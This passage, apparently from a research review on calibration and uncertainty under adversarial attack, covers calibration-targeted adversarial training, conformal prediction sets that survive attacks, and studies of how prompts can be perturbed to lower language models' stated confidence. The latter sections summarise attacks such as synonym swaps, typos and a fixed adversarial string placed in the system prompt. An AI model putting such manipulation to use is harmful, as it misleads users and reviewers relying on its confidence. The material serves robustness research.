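Emde and colleagues then trained networks on images perturbed to worsen calibration, instead of to raise the classification loss. They used this method for ten extra passes over the data, on smoothed networks that had already had adversarial training. At a radius of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, the estimated worst ECE fell only from 10.9% to 10.0%, but at a radius of 1.0 it fell from 56.4% to 47.1%, with similar certified accuracy. The worst Brier score at that radius fell from 0.36 to 0.25.

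These are the best results from many training settings, which favours the new method, though Emde and colleagues report that extra standard adversarial training could not match it. On ImageNet the gains were only one or two percentage points. The results show that calibration under attack can be trained for directly, but a worst-case ECE of 47% is still a very weak guarantee, and nobody could safely use it to set a threshold.

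### Prediction sets that survive an attack

A coverage guarantee can be more useful than a calibration guarantee because it applies directly to the prediction set the user receives. An attack breaks the usual coverage guarantee of conformal prediction, so Emde and colleagues point to methods by Hechtlinger and co-authors (2019) and Gendler and co-authors (2022) that build the prediction sets on certified models.

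The basic idea is to widen the sets by lowering the cut-off by as much as an attacker could move the scores. In the earlier example, the 90% set contained every label with a probability of at least 0.2. Suppose a certificate shows that no attack within the budget can change a label's probability by more than 0.1. If the right label had a probability of at least 0.2 on the clean image, it still has at least 0.1 on the attacked one. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 therefore keeps the coverage at 90% or more under any such attack.

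The sets also become larger. The prediction of 50% cat, 30% dog, 10% deer and 10% frog used to give {cat, dog} and now gives all four labels.

Such a guarantee protects against only one of the attacker's two aims. It makes errors hard to slip through, because an attack can't push the right label out of the sets more often than the user agreed to. But an attacker can still enlarge the sets by spreading probability over more classes. Coverage then stays valid, and a person has to sort out the extra doubtful cases.

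### Stated confidence in language models

A language model can give its confidence in words, for example "B, 80%". Many commercial models don't expose their internal probabilities, so this may be the only estimate a user can get from a single answer. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested how easily an attacker can lower this stated confidence. They mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, both now old, on general, medical and multi-step reasoning questions.

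Some attacks made small changes to the question, such as using synonyms or adding typing errors. Others added a fixed string of words to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, so that one string could affect many users' questions. Average stated confidence fell by up to 30%. An attack that substituted, swapped or removed words lowered confidence on 43% of questions, and the average drop on those questions was 18 percentage points. Most of the defences Obadinma and Zhu tried were ineffective or counterproductive.

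The attacks often changed the answers as well, in some settings for every question the model had originally got right. So unlike Galil and El-Yaniv's attacks, these don't change confidence alone. They also aim only to lower confidence, which would suit an attacker who wants to flood reviewers. A separate and probably more important question is whether an attacker could as easily make a language model sound sure of a wrong answer.

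Averaging the stated confidence over several sampled answers didn't help. With Llama-3-8B on one set of questions, the word-changing attack lowered confidence in 67% of cases with averaging and in about 20% without it. Some of that difference may be an artefact, because an average varies slightly from run to run, and an attack that makes several attempts and counts any decrease as a success will sometimes succeed by chance.

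Text also has no clear equivalent of the perturbation budget. Changing a pixel by 8/255 almost never changes what a photograph shows, but removing the word "not" can reverse a question. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) notes that small changes in wording often change the meaning, so variation between rewordings may not reflect the model's confidence. Lower confidence after a word is removed may also be appropriate.

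Ordinary rewording seems to do less harm than a deliberate search. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how stable a model's stated confidence is when the prompt changes. The average stability score was 0.986 when the request for an answer was reworded and 0.913 when the request for a confidence level was reworded. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less stable than larger ones. The difference between rewording and deliberate search resembles the difference between random noise and adversarial perturbations in images, although the two studies used different models and measures.

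Coverage guarantees run into the same difficulty with text. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers a system whose developers calibrate it on people's original questions, but which then receives questions that users or other software have reworded. The usual guarantee applies if the calibration questions have been through the same rewording. If only the new questions have, the guarantee needs extra assumptions about how rewording changes the scores. A certificate can limit how much the scores change for every image perturbation within the budget, but a similar limit for text would first have to define which rewordings it covers.
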